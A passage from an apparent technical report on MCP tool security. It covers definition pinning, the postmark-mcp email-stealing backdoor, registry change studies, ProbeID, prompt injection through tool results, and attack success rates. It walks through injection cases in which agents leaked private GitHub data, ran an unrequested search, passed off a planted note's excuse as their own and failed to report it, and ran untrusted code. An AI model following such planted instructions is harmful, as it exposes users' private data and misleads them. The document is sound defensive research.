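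1. When an employee approves the helpdesk server, the client or scanner takes the definition of `read_ticket` exactly as the server returned it.
2. It converts the definition to a standard form, for example by sorting the fields, so that formatting makes no difference.
3. It computes a hash of the result and stores it with the names of the server and the tool.
4. When the server next sends its tool list, the client or scanner hashes the new definition in the same way and compares the two hashes.
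5. If they differ, it raises an alert. A client can also withhold the tool until someone approves the new text.

With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly write a second definition with the same hash. Mistakes in the comparison are a more realistic problem. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared a scanner's stored hashes with current text and at first found 781 mismatches. Of these, 34 were false because the scanner had removed surrounding spaces before hashing and the comparison had not.

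A hash of the description alone would miss an attack through a parameter name, such as Kosman's. A changed definition can also reach the agent before anyone runs MCP-Scan again, unless the client checks every tool list before passing it to the model.

Even perfect pinning does not detect changes to the server's code or endpoint. A matching hash proves that the text of the definitions is the same, but that text does not include the code that runs during a call. Signed definitions have the same limit. If the endpoint moves and the new host returns the old definitions, the hashes still match.

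Pinning also accepts whatever the server returned at approval. If the definition of `read_ticket` was already poisoned, the client stores the hash of the poisoned version and would raise its first alert when the vendor removed the hostile instruction.

A client can pin other things besides definitions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, recommends storing the host name of each remote server and a digest of each installed package, which is a hash of the package file. Each check covers a different part of the problem:

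| Change | Hash of the definition | Digest of the package | Stored host name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Detects it | Detects it if it came with a new package | Misses it |
| Code behind the same definition | Misses it | Detects it in the package, but not in dependencies installed separately | Misses it |
| Endpoint behind the same name | Misses it if the new host returns the same definitions | Does not apply | Detects it |

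Only someone who installs the server can pin its package. The support company could do this for the mail server but not for the vendor's helpdesk server. Remote servers like the vendor's are becoming more common. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted the entries in the official registry on 14 July and 22 August. The share available only as remote services rose from 42.6% to 49.7% and overtook the share available only as local packages.

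### The postmark-mcp incident

In September 2025, the publisher of the postmark-mcp package changed its code without changing its tool definition. The package let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial email service, and was available on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. Postmark was not involved in the package and had not yet published its own MCP server on npm.

Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, reports that the package worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then added one line of code that blind-copied an outside address on any email an assistant sent with the package's main tool. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in a public database of malicious software, also lists 1.0.16 as the first harmful version.

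Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* compares versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and finds only one notable difference, the blind copy. The tool's name and parameters were the same, so a pinned definition would have matched. A metadata scan of the malicious version would have found an ordinary email tool. The tool's result did not reveal the blind copy either, since it still confirmed the email and named only the intended recipient. The version number reported to clients gave no warning, because the code of release 1.0.18 identified the server as version 1.0.0.

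Snyk recommends running MCP-Scan but acknowledges that this attack used a backdoor in code rather than hostile text. Koi found it by monitoring packages for suspicious changes in behaviour. A company that had tested version 1.0.15 and configured its host to run exactly that release would have kept the clean code. If the configuration named only the package, the host could have fetched a newer release when it later restarted.

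Koi presents the case as a betrayal of trust built up over time, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. But by Snyk's dates, version 1.0.0 of this package appeared on 15 September and version 1.0.18 by 17 September, so the fifteen clean releases may look like a track record but spanned only about two days.

The package had disappeared from npm by 25 September. Installed copies kept running and would have kept blind-copying emails to the attacker until users removed them. Nobody knows how many emails the attacker received. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day, based on 1,500 weekly downloads and guesses about how many of those were in active use and how much email each organisation sent.

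### How often servers change

Large studies of change in MCP have mostly used the official registry, which stores a short entry for each server. Bharti reconstructed 120 snapshots of it, covering 19,099 servers over 88.6 days from 30 April to 28 July 2026. For each server, Bharti hashed the full entry and, separately, its description. The table shows how many entries had changed at least once within a given time:

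| Time since first observation | Any part of the entry | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 30-day figures are the most reliable, because only servers from the registry's early months could be followed for 89 days. But none of these figures covers tool definitions. The description in a registry entry is at most 100 characters long, and the model gets its tool descriptions from the server itself. A vendor can rewrite every tool definition without changing the registry entry. So the table cannot show what share of metadata scans are out of date after a month.

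The study does show that change is very uneven. About three-quarters of the servers that Bharti could follow for long enough never changed their entry, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. This makes a simple average misleading. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If every server were equally likely to change each day, the share that changed within 30 days would be:

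```
1 - (1 - 0.01465)^30 = 0.358
```

The true figure was a third of that, because many of the changes were repeats on the same servers. New servers also changed more often than older ones. In one group that Bharti followed for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

Kraishan used the registry's version history instead of daily snapshots. The August 2026 registry held 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had more than one published version. For 51.1% of those 8,900, the description, packages or remote endpoints had changed between versions. Kraishan classes a change as silent if the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed, and 40.6% of the servers had at least one silent change. Any rewritten description counts as silent under this definition, so the figure includes corrected typos.

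Most of the difference between this result and Bharti's much lower one comes from the choice of servers, since a server with only one version cannot have changed between versions. Kraishan's 4,547 changed servers are about 21% of the whole registry, close to Bharti's 19.1% at 89 days, although Kraishan's records go back almost a year.

In the same data, 370 of the 8,900 servers (4.2%) moved their remote endpoint to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Kraishan believes that "most are surely routine migrations", but nothing in the registry distinguishes a migration from a takeover, and installed clients receive no notice of the move. The share would be higher among remote servers alone, since a server that runs only on the user's machine has no remote endpoint to move.

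The registry has no field for tool definitions, so none of its 72,606 version records contains one. A user therefore cannot use the registry to find out when the description of `read_ticket` changed.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) directly tested whether tool lists change, though over a very short period. Padilla's program, Corvus, requested a server's tool list, either waited 30 seconds or called a tool, and then requested the list again. It reported a rug pull if the tools' names or schema hashes differed and the server had not announced a change. Corvus audited 414 live servers on the public internet in July.

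Padilla gives no separate count for this test, but combines its results with other forms of tool poisoning, such as hidden instructions in descriptions, in a category that covers 47 servers. The test could have found anywhere from 0 to 47 changing servers, so it gives no useful estimate of how common they are. It would also have missed a server like productivity-suite, which waited for three calls, or one that announced its malicious change as the protocol provides.

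Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were unreachable for a second scan three days later. Padilla attributes this mainly to temporary deployments. If such a service returns at another address, users cannot easily tell whether an old scan result applies to it.

Most of the changes in these studies are probably harmless. Kraishan also searched the source code of 14,353 servers for known patterns of tool poisoning and found none. The search could have missed disguised instructions, but it suggests that crude poisoning is very rare in the registry. However, servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious-looking flaw in their code. Kraishan interprets both as signs of immature development, so frequent change may be a reason to suspect carelessness more than malice.

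### Checking behaviour with repeated calls

If a tool's code can change while its definition stays the same, a client might check what the tool returns. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this by comparing a tool's current answers with those it recorded when someone approved the tool.

When a tool is approved, ProbeID uses the tool's input schema to generate test calls, or probes, with varied and extreme values. It sends them to the trusted tool and records the answers. It then removes details that can change even when the tool hasn't, such as timestamps, and puts the fields in a fixed order. Before the agent uses the tool later, ProbeID repeats a random selection of the probes and measures how far each new answer is from the recorded one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different).

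Some honest tools give slightly different answers each time, so ProbeID allows for that. When it checks a single tool, it accepts the tool if the average distance is at most:

```
s + sqrt(ln(2 / δ) / (2m))
```

Here *s* is how far the trusted tool's answers differed from each other at approval, *m* is the number of probes, and δ is a chosen error probability, which Chen and colleagues set at 0.05. If a tool's answers never vary, *s* is zero, and the limit is 0.24 with 32 probes and 0.06 with 512. With one probe the limit is 1.36, which is above the largest possible distance, so the tool always passes.

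Small changes are hard to detect. In a test on tools that ran locally, replacements that changed about one answer in twenty went undetected on 14 of 22 tools, even with 512 probes. Chen and colleagues later devised stricter limits that rejected some replacements with about half as many probes.

#### Eleven weeks of real tools

Chen and colleagues also fixed the versions of 16 real servers, recorded the output of 59 tools on them, and repeated the same calls 11 times over 77 days. The sample was not random, because they chose servers from reputable publishers and tools that needed no login and changed no data.

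Seven tools drifted beyond their normal variation, but nothing suggests that the changes were malicious. Three belonged to a weather server, whose answers would be expected to change. A tool that recommends Amazon cloud documentation reached a distance of 0.10 after one day and 1.00 after 55 days. Chen and colleagues attribute this drift to the documentation service behind the tool but do not identify the exact cause.

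The other three tools changed after the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same versions. The servers used a library for checking inputs but did not require a specific version of it, and after the reinstallation some error messages took a different form. Fixing a package's version therefore does not fix the versions of all its dependencies. A lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency, would have prevented this change.

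When Chen and colleagues applied one setting of their check to the final answers, it rejected only three of the seven tools that had drifted. Three of the four it accepted had only one recorded probe, so the check could not have rejected them. It also rejected one tool because of a fault in the test setup.

#### An agent with replaced servers

A second experiment tested whether ProbeID protects an agent from a rug pull. It used 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent works with live MCP servers. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model. The researchers built replacements for four servers that did mathematics, unit conversions, medical calculations and scientific computing. The replacements had identical tool definitions but returned some wrong values, which the researchers identified by repeating each of the agent's calls on the genuine server.

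| Replaced servers | Calls with wrong values | Tasks affected | Calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ProbeID | 93 of 1,476 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| With ProbeID, up to 512 probes per check | 20 of 1,159 | 9 of 16 | 102 |

ProbeID refused nothing in 269 checks with the genuine servers. Repeating the whole experiment twice gave the same numbers of affected tasks, although the number of wrong values varied a little.

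The remaining wrong values all came from two tools, and more probes would not have helped with either. One tool calculated a property of a matrix that the agent had stored earlier. The probes referred to matrices that did not exist, so the genuine tool and its replacement returned the same error. The other tool accepted lists of conversions, but ProbeID could generate only seven different probes for it, and none used a conversion that the replacement had altered.

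Every task passed the benchmark with and without ProbeID, so by that measure the refusals caused no failures. This is weak evidence, because every task had also passed when 15 of the 16 contained wrong values. One task passed even though ProbeID refused all seven of the agent's calls to the unit converter. Someone would have to check the final answers to learn whether the refusals did any harm.

The protected run needed 126,428 probe calls, almost 100 for every call the agent made. A simpler rule, which counted any difference between two answers as a complete mismatch, needed only 8,412. It gave about the same protection, leaving 22 wrong values and eight affected tasks. Chen and colleagues had seen earlier results when they chose this setting, so new tools would be a fairer test.

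ProbeID would be hard to use on the whole support assistant. Every probe of `send_email` might send a message, so the company would need a test copy of the mail server. The answer from `lookup_customer` changes whenever a customer moves, which would look like drift unless the probes used fixed test records. Someone would also have to record new answers after each legitimate update.

More seriously, ProbeID checks only what a tool returns, so it would have accepted the malicious version of postmark-mcp, whose theft left the answer unchanged. A server that recognised the probes could also answer them correctly and misbehave on other calls. ProbeID chooses its probes in secret to prevent this, but a server that repeatedly receives the same set could learn to recognise them.

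### When to scan again

A scanner that runs at fixed intervals leaves a delay between a change and the next scan. If the change happens at a random time, the average delay is half the interval:

| Check | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly scan | 15 days | 30 days |
| Weekly scan | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| Daily scan | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Hash check by the client at every listing | None for definitions | None for definitions |

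These delays apply only if the scanner receives the changed definition and notices it. An attacker who runs a remote server can see when the scanner connects, change the definitions an hour later and restore them before the next day's scan. Scanning at unpredictable times makes this riskier for the attacker. If scans came at random but averaged one a day, a change that lasted six hours would have about a 22% chance of coinciding with one. However, changes that stay in place would take longer to detect, 24 hours on average instead of 12.

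A hash check at every listing avoids this problem because the client examines the same text it passes to the model. If the client had pinned the original version, the check would have raised an alert when productivity-suite changed its metadata.

The number of alerts depends on how often definitions change, which the registry studies do not measure. A company with 50 servers would see changes on about two of them a month if definitions changed as often as registry descriptions, and on about six if they changed as often as full registry entries. People can review that many changes properly, especially if the alert shows the old and new text side by side. If there were many more, they might start approving changes without reading them.

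An organisation that scans a whole registry has to decide which of thousands of servers to scan again. Concentrating on those that changed most in the past seems sensible. In Bharti's data, 13.8% of the servers whose descriptions were rewritten in the first half of the study had them rewritten again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the others.

Bharti tested this policy by ranking servers on their past changes and choosing the top 5% for another audit. This caught about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed, four times as many as a random choice would catch. The share falls to about 10% if servers that joined the registry after the ranking are also counted.

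The policy failed mainly because so few servers had a history of changes. In one test, only 613 of 12,193 servers had ever changed their description, and a 5% budget covered 609 servers. Any larger budget had to include servers with no past changes to rank them by. About half of the servers whose descriptions changed later were new arrivals, so a ranking based on past changes could not include them.

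Bharti instead recommends rescanning a description as soon as its hash changes and scanning the full registry regularly. In a registry of about 19,000 servers, roughly 39 descriptions changed each day. Rescanning the full registry takes about 2,700 scans a day if done weekly, or 630 if done monthly. AI-Infra-Guard cost $0.50 per server in Zhao and colleagues' test. At that price, rescanning the changed descriptions would cost about $20 a day, and the weekly schedule would cost about $1,350 a day.

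Frequent scans are little use if the scanner reads old data. Bharti examined 18,543 current results from a scanner that judged registry descriptions, and 747 of them referred to text that was no longer published. In 368 cases, the description had changed after the scan. In the other 379, it had already changed, but the scanner used an outdated copy of the registry. Bharti has since stopped the scanner from judging any copy more than 24 hours old.

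Hashes can also trigger new scans of code that a company installs itself. The support company could re-examine the mail server whenever its package or lockfile changed, and keep using the old version until it had examined the new one. But the helpdesk vendor can replace the code behind `read_ticket` at any time without changing any hash the company has.

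## What if the harmful instruction arrives in a tool's result?

The definition of `read_ticket` says that the tool returns the text of a support ticket. Suppose this description is accurate, the vendor is honest, and the server never changes. A stranger can still submit a ticket that begins with an ordinary complaint and ends with a paragraph asking the assistant to look up another customer and email that customer's record to an outside address. When an employee asks the assistant to answer the ticket, `read_ticket` correctly returns the whole text, and the host passes it to the model.

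Output-borne injection is prompt injection that arrives in a tool's result, not in its definition. Security researchers usually call it indirect prompt injection, a broader term that also covers hostile text an agent reads without using MCP. An attacker has to run a server or take one over to poison a tool definition, but needs only a company's contact form to put harmful instructions in a ticket that a tool later returns.

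### How hostile text gets into a result

A tool result can contain hostile text for three reasons:

- The server is malicious. The vendor's own code adds an instruction to the ticket before returning it.
- The server is honest but relays text that any outsider can write, such as tickets, emails or product reviews.
- The server is honest but an attacker has taken over its data source. Someone who breaks into the database behind `lookup_customer` could put an instruction in the notes on a customer.

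In a malicious server, a scanner could find the code that adds the harmful instruction, although both scanners that Zhao and colleagues tested missed most such servers. If a benign server returns the instruction, its metadata is true and its code does what the metadata describes, so even a perfect scanner would correctly pass it.

| What the attacker controls | Tool definition | Server code | What an inspection of the server could find |
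|---|---|---|---|
| The server | Leaves out the harmful part | Malicious | The code that adds the text, if the inspector can read it |
| A ticket | True | Honest | Nothing |
| The database behind the server | True | Honest | Nothing |

The other checks on definitions fail for the same reason. A pinned hash of `read_ticket` still matches, and every caller receives the same tool list. An output schema could require the result to have a ticket number and a body, but the body has to be free text because customers describe their problems in their own words.

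Hostile text is easier to anticipate in tickets than in a customer database. Anyone who reads the definition of `read_ticket` can work out that strangers write the tickets. But the customer database belongs to the company or its vendor, and people tend to trust it, so they may never think of `lookup_customer` as a source of hostile text.

An attacker who controls the database may not need an instruction. If the attacker replaces a customer's email address, the assistant will look up the record and send its private reply to the wrong person. The model has followed only the employee's request, and the record contains no suspicious sentence. Zhao and colleagues count false information among the attacks a malicious server can make through its results. Their example is an investment tool that usually gives sound analysis but at some point urges the user to buy a particular stock. A compromised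 data source could do the same through a server that is not itself malicious.

### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published on 26 May 2025, demonstrated an attack that used only text from an outsider. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read and change the code repositories that a user's account can reach, which may include private ones. Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository.

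The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a small Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal information. They filed an issue on the Pacman repository, as any stranger could, with instructions for an agent that read it. Acting as the account's owner, they then asked Claude Desktop, running the then very recent Claude 4 Opus, to look at the repository's open issues.

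The agent read through the issues until it reached the planted one. It then copied data from the private repositories into a pull request on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

The server returned the issue exactly as the researchers had written it, and the owner's account had permission to open the private repositories. Invariant Labs therefore concludes that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. A metadata scan would have found accurate tool definitions from a reputable publisher.

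Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. But Invariant Labs points out that many users choose to allow all calls and stop checking them. The researchers demonstrated the attack with one model on their own account and reported no success rate. The firm also sold security products for agents and recommended them in the same article. Still, one success is enough to show that the attack does not require a dishonest or faulty tool.

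In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began checking for secrets, such as login credentials, in MCP tool calls that involve public repositories. GitHub acknowledged that public content, including issues, can trick an agent into pasting credentials into a tool call. Scanning helps with credentials because they often have a recognisable format. It would probably not have stopped this leak, because a salary or a plan to move abroad looks like ordinary text.

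### Tests on a 2026 model

In 2026, the security company Reco tested an agent much like the support assistant. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and could query a company's customer-relationship system, where sales staff record their contacts and deals. Reco planted a note in one record to try to make the agent look up an unrelated deal.

Before drafting a follow-up message, the agent searched for the other company named in the note, though the user hadn't asked it to. It told the user it wanted to avoid a clash with an existing deal, presenting the note's excuse as its own. The agent's instructions required it to report planted notes, but it didn't report this one. Reco reports that the same model refused to reveal credentials or adopt a persona that an attacker had planted, yet followed an instruction that looked like a helpful next step.

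The harm in this test was small. The agent showed one user some information from the company's own system, and nothing went to an outsider. The result matters mainly because the author of a record chose one of the agent's tool calls. In the support assistant, the equivalent would be a ticket that led the model to call `lookup_customer` for another customer. The attacker would see that customer's data only if the assistant included it in its reply.

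Attacks on the same model could also do more damage. *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) describes ten trials by an individual researcher. Hostile tool results sometimes led a coding agent to run untrusted code when the user had asked only for a summary, although the agent refused in two trials and safety classifiers reacted in four. Both results come from people who set out to make the agent fail, so they do not show how often real attacks succeed.

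### Error messages

Kosman showed that an error message, like a ticket or a record, can carry an injection. The model uses error messages to correct its calls, so a false one can present a harmful step as the fix.

Kosman built a calculator tool with a harmless description. When the model called it to add two numbers, the tool returned an error that listed the contents of a private file as a required input. The model read the file with a tool from another server and repeated the call with the contents included. The calculator then returned the correct sum, so a user who looked only at the final answer would have seen nothing wrong.

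In a second example, Kosman moved the attack out of the MCP server. A weather tool sent a date to an outside weather service and passed on whatever came back. The tool's description and code were both clean. The weather service sent the false error, and could delay it until requests looked like real use instead of testing. Reading the tool's source code would not have revealed the attack, because the hostile text was on a machine that the server's author did not control.

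The helpdesk server could have the same weakness if `lookup_customer` fetches its records from another company. The tool's definition might mention that company, but would not show whether an attacker had broken into its systems. Kosman gives no success rates for either example, and the models available then were much easier to mislead than the best current ones.

### Success rates in 2025

Zhao and colleagues, who ran the scanner test, also measured how often attacks by malicious servers worked. They tested ten pairings of host and model, using five models from 2025 and three hosts: Claude Desktop, Cursor and a small assistant they built with a toolkit called fast-agent. They ran each attack 15 times on each pairing, starting a new conversation every time.

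The attack through tool results succeeded in all 150 trials, where success meant that harmful content in a result reached the user. Zhao and colleagues explain that the hosts did not filter results and that every model relayed the content. This does not show that the models would have followed every instruction in a tool result. Relaying a deceptive link fails to protect the user, but it is a different failure from following an instruction to send someone private files.

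A similar attack through a server's resources had much more varied results. The researchers could test it on six pairings:

| Model | Host | Successful attacks through resource contents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Desktop | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | fast-agent | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Desktop | 100% |
| GPT-4o | fast-agent | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | fast-agent | 93.3% |
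| o3 | fast-agent | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 failed in all 15 trials on Claude Desktop but in only two of 15 on fast-agent. Claude Desktop gave the model the resource as a text file, while fast-agent inserted the same resource's contents directly into the user's message. Further experiments confirmed that this difference affected how the model interpreted the planted instructions.

A scan of the server could not have predicted this difference, because the server was the same in both cases. A vendor also cannot promise that its tools' results are safe for every customer, because the effect of those results partly depends on the customer's host and model.

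With only 15 trials, a rate of 0% or 100% is less certain than it looks. An attack that really worked 82% of the time would still succeed in all 15 trials about one time in 20, and one that worked 18% of the time would fail in all 15 equally often. The gap between the two hosts is far too large for the small sample to explain, but o3's perfect score does not show that it was immune.

### How well current models resist

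The best models of 2026 resist known attacks far better. Much of the evidence comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems and runs public competitions in which people write injections to fool leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including researchers from several AI companies and the British and American governments, describe one such competition. Gray Swan has turned the entries into a benchmark with 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen. An attack succeeds if it causes a seriously harmful action, such as stealing or destroying data or making an unwanted payment.

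Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that a single attack from this benchmark succeeded 0.1% of the time. An attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario had a 1.0% chance of at least one success. In the tool-use scenarios, which most resemble the support assistant, that chance was 0.0%. For most of the other companies' models in the comparison, the chance with 15 attempts was between 24% and 53%. The lowest among them was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

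Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on a nearly identical set of attacks, compared with 27.0% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures for Fable 5.1 and Astra are not strictly comparable because OpenAI tested a version with safeguards on, while Anthropic turned off its protections against prompt injection but kept its classifiers for other kinds of misuse.

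These rates measure how the models handle attacks that people wrote earlier for other models. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models, but nobody had adapted them to Fable 5.1. Anthropic notes that models usually do worse on attacks from competitions that targeted them, and it leaves such models out of its comparison.

#### Attackers who adapt

Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to improve its injections. The newest version had already practised on the test's 40 coding scenarios. In the test, it had 200 attempts at each scenario and succeeded in 56.87% of all attempts, with at least one success in 38 of the 40 scenarios.

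Almost all of this depended on an unusual feature of the product, a classifier that passes requests it flags as possible hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 64% of the requests in this test went to Opus 4.8, including every one that led to a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself did. This suggests that Fable 5.1 is very resistant, but the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the rest were not a random sample. A user's agent still has to rely on both models.

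An additional Anthropic safeguard inspects tool results before the model acts on them. It cut the share of successful attempts to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. With 200 attempts, an attacker will usually succeed at least once even at a much lower success rate.

| Model and type of task | Attacks | Attempts per scenario | Chance of at least one success |
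|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, tool use | Fixed set | 15 | 0.0% |
| Fable 5.1, all three types | Fixed set | 15 | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all three types | Fixed set | 15 | 8.5% |
| Fable 5.1, web browsing | Written by testing an earlier model | 10 | 9% (10 of 110 scenarios) |
| Fable 5.1, coding | Trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 95% (38 of 40) |
| Fable 5.1, coding, with results inspected | Trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 90% (36 of 40) |

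The coding results probably overstate the danger to a support assistant. Anthropic describes the test as deliberately generous to the attacker, who in reality would not know the details of the target system and would risk discovery with each attempt. The rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was also under 10% in the benchmark's tool-use scenarios, compared with about half in its coding scenarios. However, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and did not let it adapt to Fable 5.1. An attacker who could adapt to Fable 5.1 might find more attacks that work.

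Results from OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, also suggest that testing with human-written attacks can make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1, an older model, on a copy of the arena from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. It found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, but OpenAI had trained the model against the same kind of attacker, so a different kind might succeed more often.

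#### From one attempt to many

A success rate of 0.21% per attempt, which is what 99.79% resistance leaves, sounds negligible. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would have this chance of succeeding at least once:

```
1 - 0.9979^200 = 0.34
```

Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In an older Gray Swan test, 4.7% of single strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. The 34% above is therefore probably too high for repeated attacks on one system.

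Independence is a better assumption when the attacker sends one message to many targets. Suppose a hostile ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, and the attacker sends it to 1,000 companies with separate assistants. It then has about a 63% chance of working on at least one of them. Each company's risk from that ticket is still only 0.1%. That may be acceptable if a successful attack would expose one customer's address, but not if it would expose the whole database.

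The risk also depends on which model the company uses. A support assistant handles many simple requests, so its owner may well choose a cheap model over the most resistant one. The September figures will also soon be out of date. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card on 11 November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Toxic flow analysis

The best argument for scanning when injection arrives in tool output is that tool definitions show what a hostile ticket could lead to, even though they cannot show the ticket itself. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the developer Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. The support assistant has all three, and Willison points out that GitHub's server alone provided them. An agent could read public issues, open private repositories and publish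 what it found in a pull request.

In July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025) added a preview of a method for finding such combinations, called toxic flow analysis, to MCP-Scan. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner collects the tools that an agent can use, from all its servers.
2. It labels each tool by how far one can trust the text it returns, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out.
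3. It builds a graph of the orders in which the agent could call the tools.
4. It looks for sequences that would break security, scores them and reports them to the user.

For the support assistant, the labels might look like this:

| Tool | Returns text from outsiders | Returns private data | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| `lookup_customer` | Only if customers enter their own details | Yes | No |
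| `send_email` | No | No | Yes |

The scanner would report the sequence `read_ticket`, `lookup_customer`, `send_email`. It has to consider sequences because the model chooses its tools as it goes along, whereas in ordinary software a programmer decides the steps in advance. An agent with 20 tools could use them in over a million possible combinations. Checking for the trifecta is still quick, because the scanner only needs to find one tool with each label.

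The analysis can find problems that a review of each tool would miss. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* argues that access reviews usually check whether each tool has a legitimate purpose, but not what untrusted text could make the tools do together. Suppose the support assistant had started with only the helpdesk server and the company later added the mail server. Each server would pass its own review, but `send_email` would complete the trifecta. A scan before the mail server was installed could warn the company.

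Toxic flow analysis also suits honest servers particularly well because it relies on the definitions to describe the tools correctly, which they do when the hostile text comes from a customer. If the server is malicious, its definitions may be false and the labels based on them wrong. For example, the labels would be wrong for a `read_ticket` tool that secretly copied tickets to an outsider.

#### Exposure and attacks

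A toxic flow is a route that an attack could take. The scanner would give the support assistant the same warning whether or not a customer had ever sent a hostile ticket. The warning would also be the same whether the assistant ran on Fable 5.1 or on a model that obeyed every instruction it read. It therefore shows how much damage an injection could do, but not whether one is present or how likely the model is to follow it.

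Many useful agents have the trifecta. The support assistant needs all three abilities to read tickets, consult records and reply to customers, so a scanner that flags it is correct but reports only what the assistant was built to do. An ordinary email account is enough to give an assistant all three, because the inbox contains private messages and text from strangers, and the account can send mail.

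Agents with many tools will nearly always trigger a warning. As a rough illustration, suppose that each tool has a 20% chance of bringing in outside text, a separate 20% chance of returning private data and another 20% chance of being able to send data out. The probability that an agent with *n* tools has all three abilities is:

```
(1 - 0.8^n)^3
```

This gives 12% for three tools, 30% for five, 71% for ten and 97% for twenty. Real tools do not follow such simple rules, and one server often supplies several abilities at once. But the trifecta should still become more likely as tools are added, so we will learn little from finding it in an agent with many tools. The scores could help by ranking the flows, although the launch announcement gives no evidence of how well they do this.

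The scanner's findings also depend heavily on the labels given to tools and sources. In the GitHub demonstration, the data left through a pull request, which is an ordinary way to contribute code but exposes the data when the repository is public. Tools like this need to be labelled as ways to send data out, along with obvious ones such as `send_email`. Each source also needs a trust label. If the customer database is labelled trusted, the scanner will miss a flow that starts with a compromised record, but if every source is labelled untrusted, it will flag every agent that can read private data and send anything out.

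Some harm doesn't require data to leave. In Reco's test, the agent ran an unwanted search and showed the result to its own user. The false email address in the customer database would cause harm through a normal sequence of calls. An analysis could include sequences like these, but it would then flag even more agents that were working properly.

In April, Thoughtworks rated the method as worth assessing and described it as a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths (*Toxic flow analysis for AI*, 2026). That seems fair if people use the method to decide which agents need protection and which tools to keep apart. A company with 20 agents could start with those that let a stranger's text reach customer records. For the support assistant, it could remove `send_email` and have an employee send every reply. This would break the reported flow, but the employee would have to read each draft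 closely enough to notice another customer's details.

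## What can a server ask for during a call?

A server can send requests of its own before it answers a tool call. When the support assistant calls `read_ticket`, for example, the helpdesk server can hold back the ticket until the client responds. It can request text from the client's model (sampling) or have the client put a question to the employee (elicitation). It can also request the list of folders it should work in, which reveals much less. A malicious server could use sampling to spend the company's model budget, and elicitation to trick an employee into giving away a password. A metadata scan may give no warning of either, because a server doesn't have to declare these requests in its tool list.

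### How the exchange works

*Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the current specification, sets out the steps:

1. The client sends a `tools/call` request for ticket 4812.
2. The server returns a result marked "input required", which contains one or more requests instead of the ticket.
3. The client collects the answers from the employee or the model.
4. The client sends the original call again with the answers attached.
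5. The server returns the ticket or asks for something else.

If the vendor had two tickets with the same number, for example, its server might return this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "which_ticket": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Two tickets have this number. Which year?",
        "requestedSchema": {
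          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "year": { "type": "string", "enum": ["2025", "2026"] }
          },
          "required": ["year"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "text that only the server understands"
}
```

The client must return the `requestState` text unchanged and must not try to interpret it. The returned text lets the server resume its work without storing anything between the two calls.

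A server may ask repeatedly during the same task. According to *Multi-round-trip requests*, Model Context Protocol's guide to the official Python library, the library's client automatically passes each request to the host's code and repeats the call until a final result arrives.

### What a scanner can find out

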